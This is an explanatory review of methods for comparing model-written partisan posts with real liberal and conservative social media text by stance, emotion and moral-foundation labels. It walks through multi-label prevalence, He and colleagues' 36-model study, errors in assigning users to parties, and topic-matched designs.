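# Measuring how closely model-written political text matches real partisan discourse in stance, emotion and moral language

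## What is compared, and why the labels do not sum to one

Large language models can write political posts in the voice of a liberal or a conservative. To measure how good the imitation is, researchers collect many such posts and many by real partisans on the same subjects, label both sets with the same software, and compare how often each label appears. The labels usually record the position a text takes on an issue, the emotions it expresses and the moral concerns it appeals to. Researchers compare sets of texts because a model can write one post that readers would take for a real conservative's, yet write a thousand that are, as a group, far more cheerful than a thousand posts by real conservatives.

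People who simulate public debate have the most direct need to know whether model-written text matches real discourse. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a synthetic social network in which each language-model agent receives a moral profile from a lookup table keyed to its ideology, plus a little random noise. The designers decide what a right-wing agent values, but only a comparison with real posts can show whether its posts carry the moral language of real right-wing users. Earlier simulations give some reason to doubt that they do. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), GPT-4 impersonated users of Trump and Clinton forums on the discussion site Reddit. Its comments looked realistic individually, but they were clearly separated from the real ones when the researchers converted all the texts into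 numerical vectors. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) reports that hashtags such as #MAGA2024 appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often in the simulated partisans' tweets as in real ones.

Auditors of political slant worry about a different problem, that a model leans one way when nobody asked it to. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 2.49 million writing requests modelled on real users' phrasings. Its results also matter to people who request a viewpoint on purpose, such as a debate coach who wants the best case for one side. When the request had a positive slant, GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 of 212 issues, but on 77 of those it kept including opposing points. Users who request a stance therefore mostly get it, though often with hedging.

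### One post, labelled three ways

Here is an invented post: "They swore the last gas tax would fix our bridges. They pocketed it, and now working families get the bill again." Its stance is against raising the gas tax, and its emotions are anger and disgust. Its moral foundations are fairness, because it accuses someone of cheating, and care, because it objects that people who can hardly afford the tax have to pay it.

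Stance is the position a text takes on a stated issue, called the target. The usual labels are favour, neutral and against. A text's stance can change with the target. If the target is repairing the state's bridges, the same post is if anything in favour. Stance also differs from tone. The survey article *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone and supportive in stance. Wording alone is also a poor guide to stance. Mohammad (2016) illustrates a stance in favour of legal abortion with a tweet insisting that the pregnant "have rights too". QCRI's *Task 6*, the web page of a stance detection competition, illustrates the opposite stance with a tweet saying that a foetus "has rights too".

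A neutral label does not always mean that the writer is neutral. Mohammad points out that a text may simply lack evidence for either side, and expects real neutrality to be recognisable in only a small number of tweets. Many labelling schemes still combine the two cases. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) gives instructions to label a text neutral if it is off the subject, merely informative or too ambiguous to classify. A corpus labelled 40% neutral under those rules may contain many undecided people or many news headlines. Current classifiers also have more trouble with the neutral label than elsewhere. In the same study, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 confused favour with against far less often than Jev, a so-called decision model, but their errors involving neutral were much closer to Jev's.

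A common list of emotions comes from another competition, described in *SemEval-2018 Task 1* (Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2018). Its eleven entries are anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, love, optimism, pessimism, sadness, surprise and trust. Several are broader than their names suggest. Disgust includes dislike and even disinterest, pessimism includes cynicism, and anticipation includes interest. Usually seven people judged each tweet, and it received every label that more than a quarter of them chose, so two votes out of seven were enough. The organisers set the threshold low because keeping only the tweets on which everyone agreed would have left only the easy ones.

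Moral foundations are a set of moral concerns that psychologists proposed to explain why people's moral judgements differ across cultures. Researchers have long used the theory to study American politics. The usual five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (sometimes called sanctity). *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) defines care as avoiding harm to others, loyalty as cooperation within one's group against outsiders, authority as deference to legitimate superiors and purity as avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination. It follows a newer version of the theory that splits fairness into equality, which concerns equal outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns people getting what they have earned. Under that scheme, the gas-tax post would probably be labelled proportionality, which covers corruption. Comparing results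 from the five-label and six-label versions requires merging some labels.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, summarise the standard finding that liberals stress care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five moral foundations about equally. Real posts do not always follow this pattern. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, labelled posts from the weeks around the 2024 US election. Among toxic posts about immigration, care was the leading foundation on both sides, at 32.7% of left-leaning posts and 34.2% of right-leaning ones. A model that made every conservative stress authority and purity would not match these posts.

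### From survey answers to free text

The question grew out of a simpler test in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans to nine language models. Each poll respondent had to choose exactly one answer, so the fractions choosing A, B, C and D sum to one. For each model, the researchers took the probability of each answer letter as the next piece of text, set refusals aside, and rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. This directly gave them two probability distributions over the same answers, which they could compare using any standard distance between distributions.

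The models were asked each question plainly, and then again with a group named, for example by telling the model to pretend to be a Democrat. On most topics, their answers to the plain questions matched the American public's about as well as Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change. Naming a group improved the match slightly. The same two kinds of prompt apply to written posts. The default prompt is a request for a text on a topic with no viewpoint named, and the steered prompt is the same request with a partisan viewpoint named.

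Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did the same across countries, using 2,556 questions from two international surveys. One of their results resembles much of what later work found in free text. When asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model put 73.9% of its probability on "morally unacceptable", while about 31% of Russians had given that answer.

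Röttger and colleagues object that people rarely give language models questionnaires, and that models often take different positions when they can write freely. They therefore had the models write essays, articles and songs, and classified the stance of each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a sixth label for refusals. On 20 issues they compared the results with the views of American voters, scoring the models and each party's voters from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favour). The models of late 2024 were on average about 0.3 from Democrats and about 0.8 from Republicans. Each text gets exactly one label, so the shares of the labels sum to one. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for the emotional and moral tone of generated tweets, but a tweet can have several labels, so the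 shares need not sum to one.

### Several labels at once

The stance labels favour, neutral and against are defined to be mutually exclusive for any one target, but a text can express both anger and disgust. A labelling is multi-label if a text can have none, one or several of the labels. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in the same way.

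The labels come from a classifier, usually a language model trained on texts that people have labelled by hand, which gives a text a score for each label. In a stance classifier the scores typically sum to one, so a score of 0.6 for "against" leaves 0.4 for the other labels. Multi-label classifiers do not have this constraint. *SpanEmo* (Alhuzali and Ananiadou, 2021) makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each of eleven emotions. It passes each emotion's score through its own sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so anger can score 0.9 and disgust 0.8 on the same post.

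Run it over a whole corpus, count the yeses, and the result is a prevalence for each label: the fraction of texts that carry it. Prevalences need not sum to one. In a corpus of N texts, every label on every text adds 1/N to the total, so the sum of the prevalences is simply the average number of labels per text. For stance that average is one. For emotions and moral foundations it depends on the corpus and on how people labelled it:

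| Corpus | Labels | Sum of prevalences |
|---|---|---|
| Model responses, Röttger and colleagues | 5 stances and refusal | 1.00 |
| English tweets, Mohammad and colleagues | 11 emotions | 2.38 |
| Arabic tweets, same source | 11 emotions | 2.31 |
| Spanish tweets, same source | 11 emotions | 1.67 |
| Tweets, Nguyen and colleagues | 5 moral foundations | 1.63 |
| News sentences, same source | 5 moral foundations | 1.18 |
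| Reddit comments, same source | 5 moral foundations | 0.96 |

By Alhuzali and Ananiadou's count, the English tweets average more than two emotions each, and only about 14% have exactly one. One tweet about a broken mocha machine at McDonald's is labelled with anger, disgust, joy and sadness. The joy label comes from the words "started off great", which many readers would take for sarcasm. How often emotions overlap depends partly on the labelling. *Seq2Emo for Multi-label Emotion Classification Based on Latent Variable Chains Transformation* (2019) reports that 86.1% of the tweets in this collection have more than one emotion, but gives 5.6% and 24.2% for two other collections. The moral figures also depend on the labelling rule. Nguyen and colleagues counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator saw it, and a stricter rule would lower all three sums.

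The Reddit row sums to 0.96 because many comments carry no moral foundation, others carry two or three, and the two effects happen to nearly cancel. This row is the most likely to mislead, since its values could be mistaken for a probability distribution with some rounding error.

### An example to carry through

The sections that follow use one invented data set, with four emotions and three corpora. The figures are prevalences.

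| | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Optimism | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conservatives | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Real liberals | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Model steered to write as a conservative | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Of 100 conservative posts, 50 are angry, 40 show disgust, 20 show fear and 10 are optimistic. That makes 120 labels, so some posts have more than one. The model's posts are half as likely to be angry and more than four times as likely to be optimistic.

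Most distances between distributions need numbers that sum to one. The common way to get them is to divide each prevalence by the sum of all the prevalences, which gives a label share. Anger's share among conservatives is 0.50 / 1.20, or about 0.42. This is the fraction of labels on conservative posts that are anger labels, whereas the prevalence of 0.50 is the fraction of conservative posts that are angry. For the model, anger's prevalence and share are both 0.25 because its prevalences already sum to one. As with Reddit, that sum is a coincidence, and some of the model's posts may still carry two emotions and others none.

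Another way to get a distribution is to count label sets. A label set is the exact combination of labels on one text, such as anger with disgust, or no labels at all. Every text has exactly one label set, so the frequencies of the sets sum to one without rescaling. But the number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of labels. Four emotions allow 16 sets, and the full eleven allow 2,048, most of which will be rare or absent in a corpus of ordinary size.

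The prevalence of each label does not determine how often two labels occur together. Among the conservatives, every post that shows disgust might also show anger, in which case 40 posts in 100 would carry both labels. Or no post might carry both. The first row of the table would be the same in either case.

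## The first full test: 36 models against liberal and conservative tweets

He and colleagues were the first to run the whole comparison, from collecting tweets to measuring distances, on a large number of models. They published it in August 2024. The findings describe 36 models from 2023 and earlier, all since replaced by newer ones, but later work has used the procedure as a template.

They set out to measure what they called affective alignment, or how closely the emotional and moral tone of a model's texts matches that of people in similar circumstances. They contrast it with positional alignment, or agreement in opinion, which the earlier survey studies measured. Two of their example texts favour masks, but one proudly calls each mask "a badge of honor", while the other calls what happens when people go without them "heartbreaking". In *Not Feeling It*, a news article from the researchers'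 institute, Cohen (2024) quotes the lead author as saying this matters because a model's emotional bias could influence which posts it flags or suppresses as a moderator.

### The human tweets

The team used two existing collections of tweets. One holds 270 million tweets about COVID-19 that 2.1 million American users posted in 2020 and 2021. The other holds about 12 million tweets about abortion that about a million American users posted from January 2022 to January 2023. That period includes the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion.

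Twitter users aren't labeled by party, so the team inferred their politics from the news they shared, using the method described in *Pandemic Culture Wars* (Rao, Guo and colleagues, 2023). The website Media Bias/Fact Check rates more than 6,000 web domains from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each user's score is the weighted average of the ratings for the links they posted. Users at 0.4 or below count as liberals and users at 0.6 or above as conservatives. A classifier trained on these users' tweets then predicts the politics of everyone else. On the COVID-19 collection, this method classified 1.6 million users as liberal and 500,000 as conservative.

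For about 35,000 of these users, Rao, Guo and colleagues compared the result with another method, based on whom people follow. The two agreed with an F1 of 0.75. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the right cases with few false alarms, so a fair number of users are probably in the wrong group. Such mistakes make liberals and conservatives look more alike than they are, which makes it harder for a model to come as close to either group as the two groups are to each other. Sorting some users by their wording could have the opposite effect, since it picks out the conservatives who sound most conservative. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

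Each collection covers five issues. The COVID-19 issues are the origins of the virus, lockdowns, masks, education and vaccines. The abortion issues are religion, bodily autonomy, fetal rights, women's health and exceptions to bans. The team took distinctive keywords for each issue from Wikipedia articles, had GPT-4 group them into narrower topics, and checked the groups by hand. This gave 26 topics on COVID-19 and 24 on abortion. A tweet belongs to a topic if it contains one of that topic's keywords, and it can belong to several topics. On 784 hand-labelled tweets, Rao, Guo and colleagues found that this method had an F1 of 0.92 for vaccines but 0.51 for origins.

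The topics vary enormously in size, as these examples show:

| Topic | Liberal tweets | Conservative tweets |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine administration | 1,233,436 | 170,415 |
| COVID-19 mask mandates and policies | 323,600 | 77,570 |
| COVID-19 lab leak hypotheses | 5,066 | 4,454 |
| Abortion rights and access | 2,054,856 | 71,246 |
| Fetal rights debate in abortion | 216,710 | 309,476 |
| Fetal rights advocacy | 90 | 382 |

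The team kept only topics with at least 1,000 tweets from each side. By their own counts, this removed two topics from each collection and left 24 on COVID-19 and 22 on abortion.

### The generated tweets

Of the 36 models, 24 were base models, which have only learned to continue text from the internet. The other 12 were instruction-tuned, which means they were further trained to follow requests. Three came from OpenAI, including GPT-3.5. The rest were open models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

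Base models continue the text they are given, so their default prompts were openings such as "Here's a tweet regarding [topic]:". Instruction-tuned models got requests such as "Compose a tweet about [topic]." The steered prompts added a phrase such as "from a liberal viewpoint", and four in ten wordings used "Democrat" or "Republican" instead of "liberal" or "conservative".

Models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so the team wrote ten versions of each kind of prompt. For every topic, they picked one of the ten at random 2,000 times and generated a tweet each time. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.9. At a setting near zero, each of the ten prompts would have produced nearly the same tweet about 200 times.

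### From tweets to a score

To detect emotions, the team used SpanEmo, which has eleven emotion labels. Alhuzali and Ananiadou report an F1 of 0.713 when they pool all its decisions, but only 0.578 when they average the eleven emotions equally, so it must be considerably weaker on some of them. The team also cites an average accuracy above 0.9 across emotions on a sample of the abortion tweets. The current version of the paper they cite, *Polarized Online Discourse on Abortion* (Rao, Chang and colleagues, 2023), reports a check on anger alone, with an F1 of 0.88 on 300 tweets. That is a good score, but it leaves optimism, which turned out to be one of the emotions that mattered most, untested on these tweets.

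The moral labels came from DAMF, a classifier that Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023) built in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* to handle unfamiliar kinds of text. It splits each foundation into a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm or authority and subversion, giving ten labels. For COVID-19 tweets, He and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.71. In Guo and colleagues' own tests, the best result on COVID-19 tweets was 0.61 when the classifier was trained only on labelled texts from elsewhere, and no version scored above 0.21 on news articles.

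The classifier could perform far worse on individual labels. In one test, it was trained on COVID-19 tweets and then used to label tweets by members of Congress. It identified 97% of the tweets that appealed to authority, but only 12% of the tweets it gave that label actually appealed to authority. The version that He and colleagues used was trained on much more varied data. But all of these figures come from human-written texts, and model-written tweets are another kind of text it was not trained on.

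The team then averaged the classifiers' scores for each label, presumably over all the tweets on a topic. The paper says "We average scores over all tweets with that emotion," but taken literally, this would ignore how common each emotion is. If 2 tweets in 100 express fear and the classifier is 90% confident about both, fear would score 0.9, the same as if all 100 expressed it. Averaging over all 100 tweets would give about 0.02. The paper also doesn't explain how the team turned the averages, which need not sum to one, into the distributions that their distance measure requires. Anyone repeating the test can look for these details in the published code.

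The score itself is simple. Let d be the Jensen-Shannon distance between the label distribution of the model's tweets on a topic and that of one group's tweets on the same topic. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no labels in common. The affective alignment S over n topics is the average of one minus this distance:

S = (1/n) × [(1 − d₁) + (1 − d₂) + … + (1 − dₙ)]

A model whose distances on three topics were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would have an alignment of 0.8. For emotions, the published version first adjusts the distributions so that related emotions, such as joy and love, count as partly the same. It doesn't adjust the distributions for moral foundations this way, so a model's emotional and moral scores are not on the same scale.

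The team also computed the score between liberals and conservatives as a benchmark. They argue that American political discourse is so divided that a model cannot be a good match for a group if it is further from that group than the group's opponents are.

### What they found

By that standard, nearly all the models failed on both collections and for both groups. In He and colleagues' earlier draft, which did not adjust for related emotions, every model failed. More sophisticated models did no better. GPT-3.5 was further from the human tweets than base models were, and after steering, it was the furthest of the twelve instruction-tuned models from both liberals and conservatives.

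On COVID-19, every model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, and the difference was statistically significant. On abortion, some models were slightly closer to liberals and others to conservatives, but none of the differences were significant. He and colleagues suspect that the training data explains why the two topics differ. The pandemic was new, so models would have learned about it largely from social media, where liberals dominate, whereas people have written about abortion for decades and in many other places.

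They don't consider a less political explanation for the liberal lean. A model that writes cheerfully about everything will be closer to whichever side is less negative, even if it has no political leaning. On the pandemic, that side was liberals, since Rao, Guo and colleagues found that conservatives used more negative moral language. On abortion, Rao, Chang and colleagues found anger in 44% of liberal tweets and 50% of conservative ones, so a cheerful model would be far from both. Scoring a few thousand happy tweets about pets against the COVID-19 tweets would test this explanation. If the pet tweets are also closer to the liberal ones, the lean comes from mood. The explanation fits the instruction-tuned models best, since the published charts of individual emotions do not include any base models.

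Those charts show GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on two topics, mask mandates and fetal rights. On masks, with either the default or the liberal prompt, both models wrote with much less anger and disgust and much more optimism than people of either party. Their tweets also had more care and loyalty and less harm and subversion. The models' tweets were concentrated on far fewer labels than people's. He and colleagues guess that developers, worried about risks, trained the models to be relentlessly optimistic. Comparing the emotions in Llama 2's tweets before and after its chat training would test this directly, and both versions were among the 36 models.

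Steering had little effect on base models, which wrote nearly the same tweets whether prompted to write as liberals or conservatives. It affected most of the instruction-tuned models. On COVID-19 emotions, 8 of the 12 moved closer to the group named in the prompt. The improvements on abortion were smaller, and some models barely changed. But even when models wrote as conservatives about COVID-19, the emotions in their tweets were still closer to those of real liberals, by about as much as without steering.

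### Why steering to either side helped with both

For the eight models that improved, prompts to write as a liberal or as a conservative brought the output closer to real tweets from both sides, not just the side named in the prompt. He and colleagues suggest that any political word in the prompt shifts the model toward political language, which is closer than its default output to how real partisans on both sides write.

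Some of this is just geometry. When a model is far from two groups that are close together, almost any step towards one is also a step towards the other. In the invented data set from the previous section, 10% of conservative posts and 20% of liberal posts are optimistic, against 45% of the posts by the model that writes as a conservative. Suppose that 70% of the same model's posts are optimistic under the default prompt. Steering then reduces its gap to conservatives from 60 points to 35, and its gap to liberals from 50 points to 25. The model has moved towards conservatives but is still 10 points closer to liberals, as it was before steering, so its lean survives.

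Geometry doesn't explain why the conservative prompt worked better than the liberal one for both groups. He and colleagues suggest that the models were already closer to liberals and so had less room to improve. They also suggest that the conservative prompt spread the models' output more evenly over the labels and moved some of it from positive to negative ones. They interpret this as an implicit bias in the models, which associate conservatives with negative feelings. But the negative feelings improved the match, because real conservatives and real liberals both post angrily. It seems at least as fair to say that the models had too positive a picture of liberals.

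Two extra prompts could separate these explanations. One would mention politics without a side, such as a request for a tweet by someone who follows politics closely. If political words matter most, this prompt should move the models' tweets toward both groups by about as much as the partisan prompts did. The other would ask for a tweet by someone who is fed up, with no mention of politics. If that works as well as the conservative prompt, the models' tweets mostly lacked anger, and the word "conservative" was one way to add it.

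### Limitations and doubtful choices

He and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only Twitter and only American liberals and conservatives. Cohen reports that they plan to look at race, age, culture and other topics. They also accept that their classifiers make mistakes, but expect the effect to be limited because the same classifier labels both sides. Both classifiers are built on BERT, a language model much smaller than most of the models whose text they label, and may miss nuances in that text. The team suggests that future studies try the language models themselves as labellers. They think the steered prompts may partly explain why the base models failed to tell liberals from conservatives.

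Some of the study's other choices are more doubtful than the paper suggests. The study sorted human tweets into topics by keyword but showed the models the topic titles, some of which imply a position, such as "COVID-19 vaccine misinformation". The real tweets under that title can include ones that spread the claims in question. A model asked to write about "misinformation" will most likely warn against it, in the voice of a public health campaign, and the study then counts the difference as emotional misalignment. The steered prompts have a similar problem. Three of the ten wordings for instruction-tuned models ask for a tweet that reflects a party's values, ideals or principles, which amounts to asking for a mission statement, and few real partisans tweet that way.

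The abortion tweets are also probably not all original posts. He and colleagues say they restricted the COVID-19 tweets to originals, but they list 3.9 million liberal tweets under women's reproductive rights alone. Rao, Chang and colleagues started from the same collection and, after removing retweets, replies and quotations, had 3.5 million tweets from both sides on all topics. If retweets are included, a single viral post can count thousands of times, and the human data partly reflects what people chose to repeat.

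Finally, every topic has the same weight in the average, so the 9,520 tweets about lab leaks count for as much as the 1.4 million about giving out vaccines. Equal weights are defensible because they stop the largest topics from dominating the average, but they require a sound list of topics. Two of the abortion topics, one about adoption as an alternative and one about abortion alternatives and fetal rights, have exactly the same number of tweets (183,936 liberal and 51,125 conservative), so they are almost certainly the same tweets counted twice.

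## Collecting human and model texts that can be compared

Most of the doubts about He and colleagues' study concern the texts, not the distance measure. A distance reflects every difference between two sets of posts, including who wrote them, what they are about and what the writers were reacting to. To measure a difference in emotion or stance, researchers have to remove these other differences first, when they collect the texts.

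### Deciding who is a partisan

Social media platforms don't record how their users vote, so researchers have to infer it or find people who have stated it. He and colleagues inferred it from the news sites that users linked to. This works on any platform where people share news, as Ameen and Healey (2026) point out in *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*, but not for people who never do. Their collection of 1.3 million posts from Bluesky and Truth Social has only about one link to a rated outlet for every 23 posts. For users without such links, researchers often use a classifier that predicts people's politics from their wording, which risks picking out the angriest conservatives.

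On Reddit, researchers can use forum membership to infer political allegiance. *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit* (2021) treats people who posted in r/The_Donald as Trump supporters, since the forum's rules admitted only supporters and threatened to remove anyone who disagreed, but 3,702 users (2.9%) posted in both the Trump and the Clinton forums. Some forums also let users display a political label next to their names. *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022) uses 91,000 such labels from a forum for political memes, and warns that some people may display an opponent's label to post stereotypes of that opponent. These accounts would be especially harmful to a comparison of human and model text, because a parody of a conservative may resemble a model's exaggerated writing.

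Politicians' posts are easy to label by party, but politicians don't write like other people. Cohen and Ruths (2013, *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*) trained a classifier on politicians' tweets, and it identified the party of other politicians 91% of the time. On ordinary users who discussed politics without declaring a side, it was right 11% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. So politicians' posts can be compared fairly with model text only if the prompt asks for a politician's post.

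The most direct evidence of people's partisanship is what they have said about themselves. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to American voter records by name and location. Many of these records include party registration, but the data lacked it for 20 states, home to 42.7% of the users. Profiles are easier to collect, and some people use them to call themselves conservative or progressive. But *Measuring Dimensions of Self-Presentation in Twitter Bios* (2023) reports a correlation of only 0.39 between partisanship estimated from profiles and from whom people follow, so two sensible methods can produce quite different groups.

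There is no single best way to choose the human writers for comparison, but the wording of the prompt is a good guide. For example, registered Republicans are the natural comparison for a prompt that uses "Republican", and members of a Trump forum are the natural comparison for one that uses "Trump supporter".

### How wrong assignments shrink the partisan gap

*Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) reports that published methods for predicting a user's party are right between 66% and 97% of the time. Much of that range depends on whom the researchers tested. One method, which looks at whom people follow, had a published accuracy of 78% but reached 96.4% on Pelrine and colleagues' users, all of whom had political words in their profiles. When Cohen and Ruths tested methods with published accuracies above 90% on ordinary users, accuracy fell to about 65%. An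 accuracy figure is therefore informative only if it was measured on the kind of people whose posts are in the corpus.

Wrong assignments mix the two groups, and the effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the prevalence of a label among real conservatives and q its prevalence among real liberals. Suppose that liberals actually wrote a fraction a of the posts in the conservative corpus, and conservatives a fraction b of the posts in the liberal corpus. If the misplaced people post like the rest of their own side, then:

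measured gap = [(1 − a)p + aq] − [(1 − b)q + bp] = (1 − a − b)(p − q)

In the invented data set, 10% of conservative posts and 20% of liberal posts are optimistic. If a fifth of the posts in each corpus belong in the other, the measured figures are 12% and 18%, and the partisan baseline, meaning the gap between the two real groups, falls from 10 points to 6. The model that writes as a conservative produces 45% optimistic posts, so its distance from conservatives only falls from 35 points to 33, and its distance from liberals only rises from 25 to 27. Compared with the smaller baseline, the model looks worse. Its measured lean towards liberals also shrinks, from 10 points to 6.

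Groups of unequal size make this worse. Suppose 1.6 million liberals and 500,000 conservatives all post equally often, and a method misclassifies 10% of each group. The 160,000 misclassified liberals make up 26% of the users labeled conservative, while misclassified conservatives make up only 3% of those labeled liberal. The measured gap between the two groups shrinks by about 30%.

Pelrine and colleagues saw a similar effect when they randomly swapped party labels in a real retweet network. The measured polarisation at the lowest published accuracy was about half of that at the highest. Researchers who have checked a sample by hand can estimate a and b and divide the measured gap by (1 − a − b), though this also magnifies sampling noise.

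### Comparing within topics

Liberals and conservatives post about different things, even within one subject. In He and colleagues' abortion data, liberals posted 24 times as many tweets as conservatives about women's reproductive rights, but fewer about fetal rights. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of tweets about fetal rights and 40% of those about reproductive rights are angry, whichever side writes them. Suppose also that a model writes 2,000 tweets on each topic and matches both percentages exactly.

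| | Tweets on fetal rights (60% angry) | Tweets on reproductive rights (40% angry) | Angry overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 309,476 | 160,381 | 53% |
| Liberals | 216,710 | 3,924,108 | 41% |
| Model | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

Conservatives appear to be 12 points angrier than liberals, though the two sides are equally angry about each topic. The model appears to lean conservative because its anger score is 3 points from the conservative score and 9 from the liberal one. Both results come entirely from the mix of topics. Pooling topics can also hide real errors, since text that is 10 points too angry on one topic and 10 points too calm on another can have errors that cancel out.

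The remedy is to compute the distance within each topic and then average the distances, as He and colleagues did. The topics need to be narrow, because within a broad topic a difference in subject can still look like a difference in mood. For example, liberals might tweet about "vaccines" mostly to say that they have had one, and conservatives mostly to complain about mandates.

### Matching the period, platform and type of post

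Posts from different periods react to different events. Ameen and Healey found that political posting on Bluesky and Truth Social in 2024 peaked in July and August, around the Republican convention and Joe Biden's withdrawal, so a sample from May would miss what people were most excited about. Hindsight is another problem, because people tweeting about lockdowns in 2020 didn't know how the pandemic would end, whereas today's models have trained on years of later text. A prompt can at least state the date and describe that week's news.

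Bluesky leans left and Truth Social leans right, so researchers who took all their liberals from one and all their conservatives from the other couldn't tell a difference between parties from a difference between sites. Ameen and Healey searched both sites with the same political keywords over the same six months and cleaned the posts in the same way. They dropped reposts and posts with fewer than three words left after removing hashtags, mentions, emojis and links. They also removed near-duplicates, which made up 8.8% of posts on Truth Social and 2.5% on Bluesky, to avoid giving repeated messages more weight on one side. The match is still imperfect because their Truth Social data also includes comments and posts found through trending hashtags.

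Longer posts have more room for emotions, so they tend to receive more labels. He and colleagues limited the OpenAI models to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) per tweet, mainly to save money, but this also kept the output fairly close to tweet length. A more careful approach is to ask the model for a specific length and then compare only human and model posts of similar length. The model's posts also need the same cleaning as the human ones. If emojis are removed only from the human posts, the model's may look more emotional than they are.

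### Free posts, replies and replaced comments

The simplest method is to prompt a model for a standalone post on a topic, as He and colleagues did. But real people usually post because something has happened or someone has annoyed them. A prompt such as "Compose a tweet about mask mandates" contains no provocation, which may explain some of the anger missing from model-written posts. Researchers can add provocation by prompting the model to reply to a real post, then compare its reply with real replies to the same post. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* matches its texts in this way.

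Researchers can match human and model texts most closely by removing a real comment from a conversation and asking the model to replace it. Each generated comment then has a human counterpart with the same topic, date, platform and type of post.

*How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* uses this design. The researchers chose people who had commented in both 2015 and 2016: 387 from r/The_Donald, with 5,488 comments in 2016, and 100 from r/HillaryClinton, with 5,220. For each 2016 comment, they gave GPT-4 the original post and the comments leading up to the missing one, and asked for the next comment. They varied the information about the author:

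- The null model had no information about the author.
- Scenario 1 gave the author's real comments from 2015, along with what each was replying to.
- Scenario 2 gave one invented comment that strongly supported the forum's candidate.
- Scenario 3 gave one invented comment that strongly opposed the candidate.

They ran each version five times. GPT-4 then labelled all the texts, real and generated, as for the candidate, neutral or against.

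| Texts | Clinton forum | Trump forum |
|---|---|---|
| Real histories from 2015 | 11.0% against | 22.3% against |
| Real comments that GPT-4 had to replace | Mostly neutral | Mostly neutral |
| Null model | Mostly neutral, 0.6% against | Mostly neutral, 1.8% against |
| Scenario 1, real history | More support than the null model, almost none against | More support than the null model, almost none against |
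| Scenario 2, invented supporter | Over half in favour | Over half in favour |
| Scenario 3, invented opponent | Under 30% against | Under 30% against |

Without a history, GPT-4 mostly stayed neutral, as did the people it was replacing. With real histories, it became more supportive and almost stopped disagreeing, even though many of the histories opposed the candidate. The invented supporters behaved as intended about twice as often as the invented opponents. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 produces agreement more easily than dissent. The wording of real Trump and Clinton supporters overlapped, but neither group's wording overlapped with that of GPT-4's impersonations.

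The conclusion about dissent is plausible, but the invented comments make it less certain. In threads from 2016, before Trump took office, the supporter says "we need Trump back" and the opponent complains about "his entire time in office". GPT-4 may have stayed neutral partly because the author didn't fit the conversation. Every author in a scenario also had the same invented comment, which probably made the generated comments more alike.

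Scenario 3 has a further problem in the Trump forum. The rules there excluded opponents, so few of their real comments are likely to have survived for comparison. It is therefore surprising that 22.3% of histories were against Trump. Either the moderators enforced the rules loosely in 2015 or GPT-4 mislabelled some comments, perhaps ironic ones.

### How much the set-up can change the result

A prompt with no stated viewpoint can still lead a model to favor one side. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared two ways of writing prompts. Templated prompts insert a phrase about the topic into a fixed sentence, such as "Write an essay about X". Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set, using real users' prompts as examples. Each set had 2,700 prompts on six topics, including climate change and the war in Ukraine. Some asked for a piece of writing, others for information or an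 opinion, and a third of each kind took no side. Three people ranked the prompts by how likely a real person was to type them, placing the model-written prompts almost level with real ones and the templated prompts last.

Chalkidis then gave both sets of prompts to GPT 5.4 mini, and three other models scored its answers from −2 to 2, with 0 as neutral. For prompts that took no side, the answers to templated prompts were on average 0.48 from neutral, compared with 0.07 for model-written prompts. The difference was much larger on some topics. When the prompts asked for a text about climate change without specifying a viewpoint, the answers scored −1.56 (strongly in favour of climate action) with templates and −0.06 with model-written prompts.

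Chalkidis traces most of this to the inserted phrases. "The Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" is meant to be neutral, but it implies criticism, and the model's answers followed that criticism. The topic title "COVID-19 vaccine misinformation", used by He et al., carries the same risk. When the prompts did take a side, the two sets still differed by 0.41 on average, though in no consistent direction. Some templates, such as "Write a reply to an article about X", didn't specify which side to argue.

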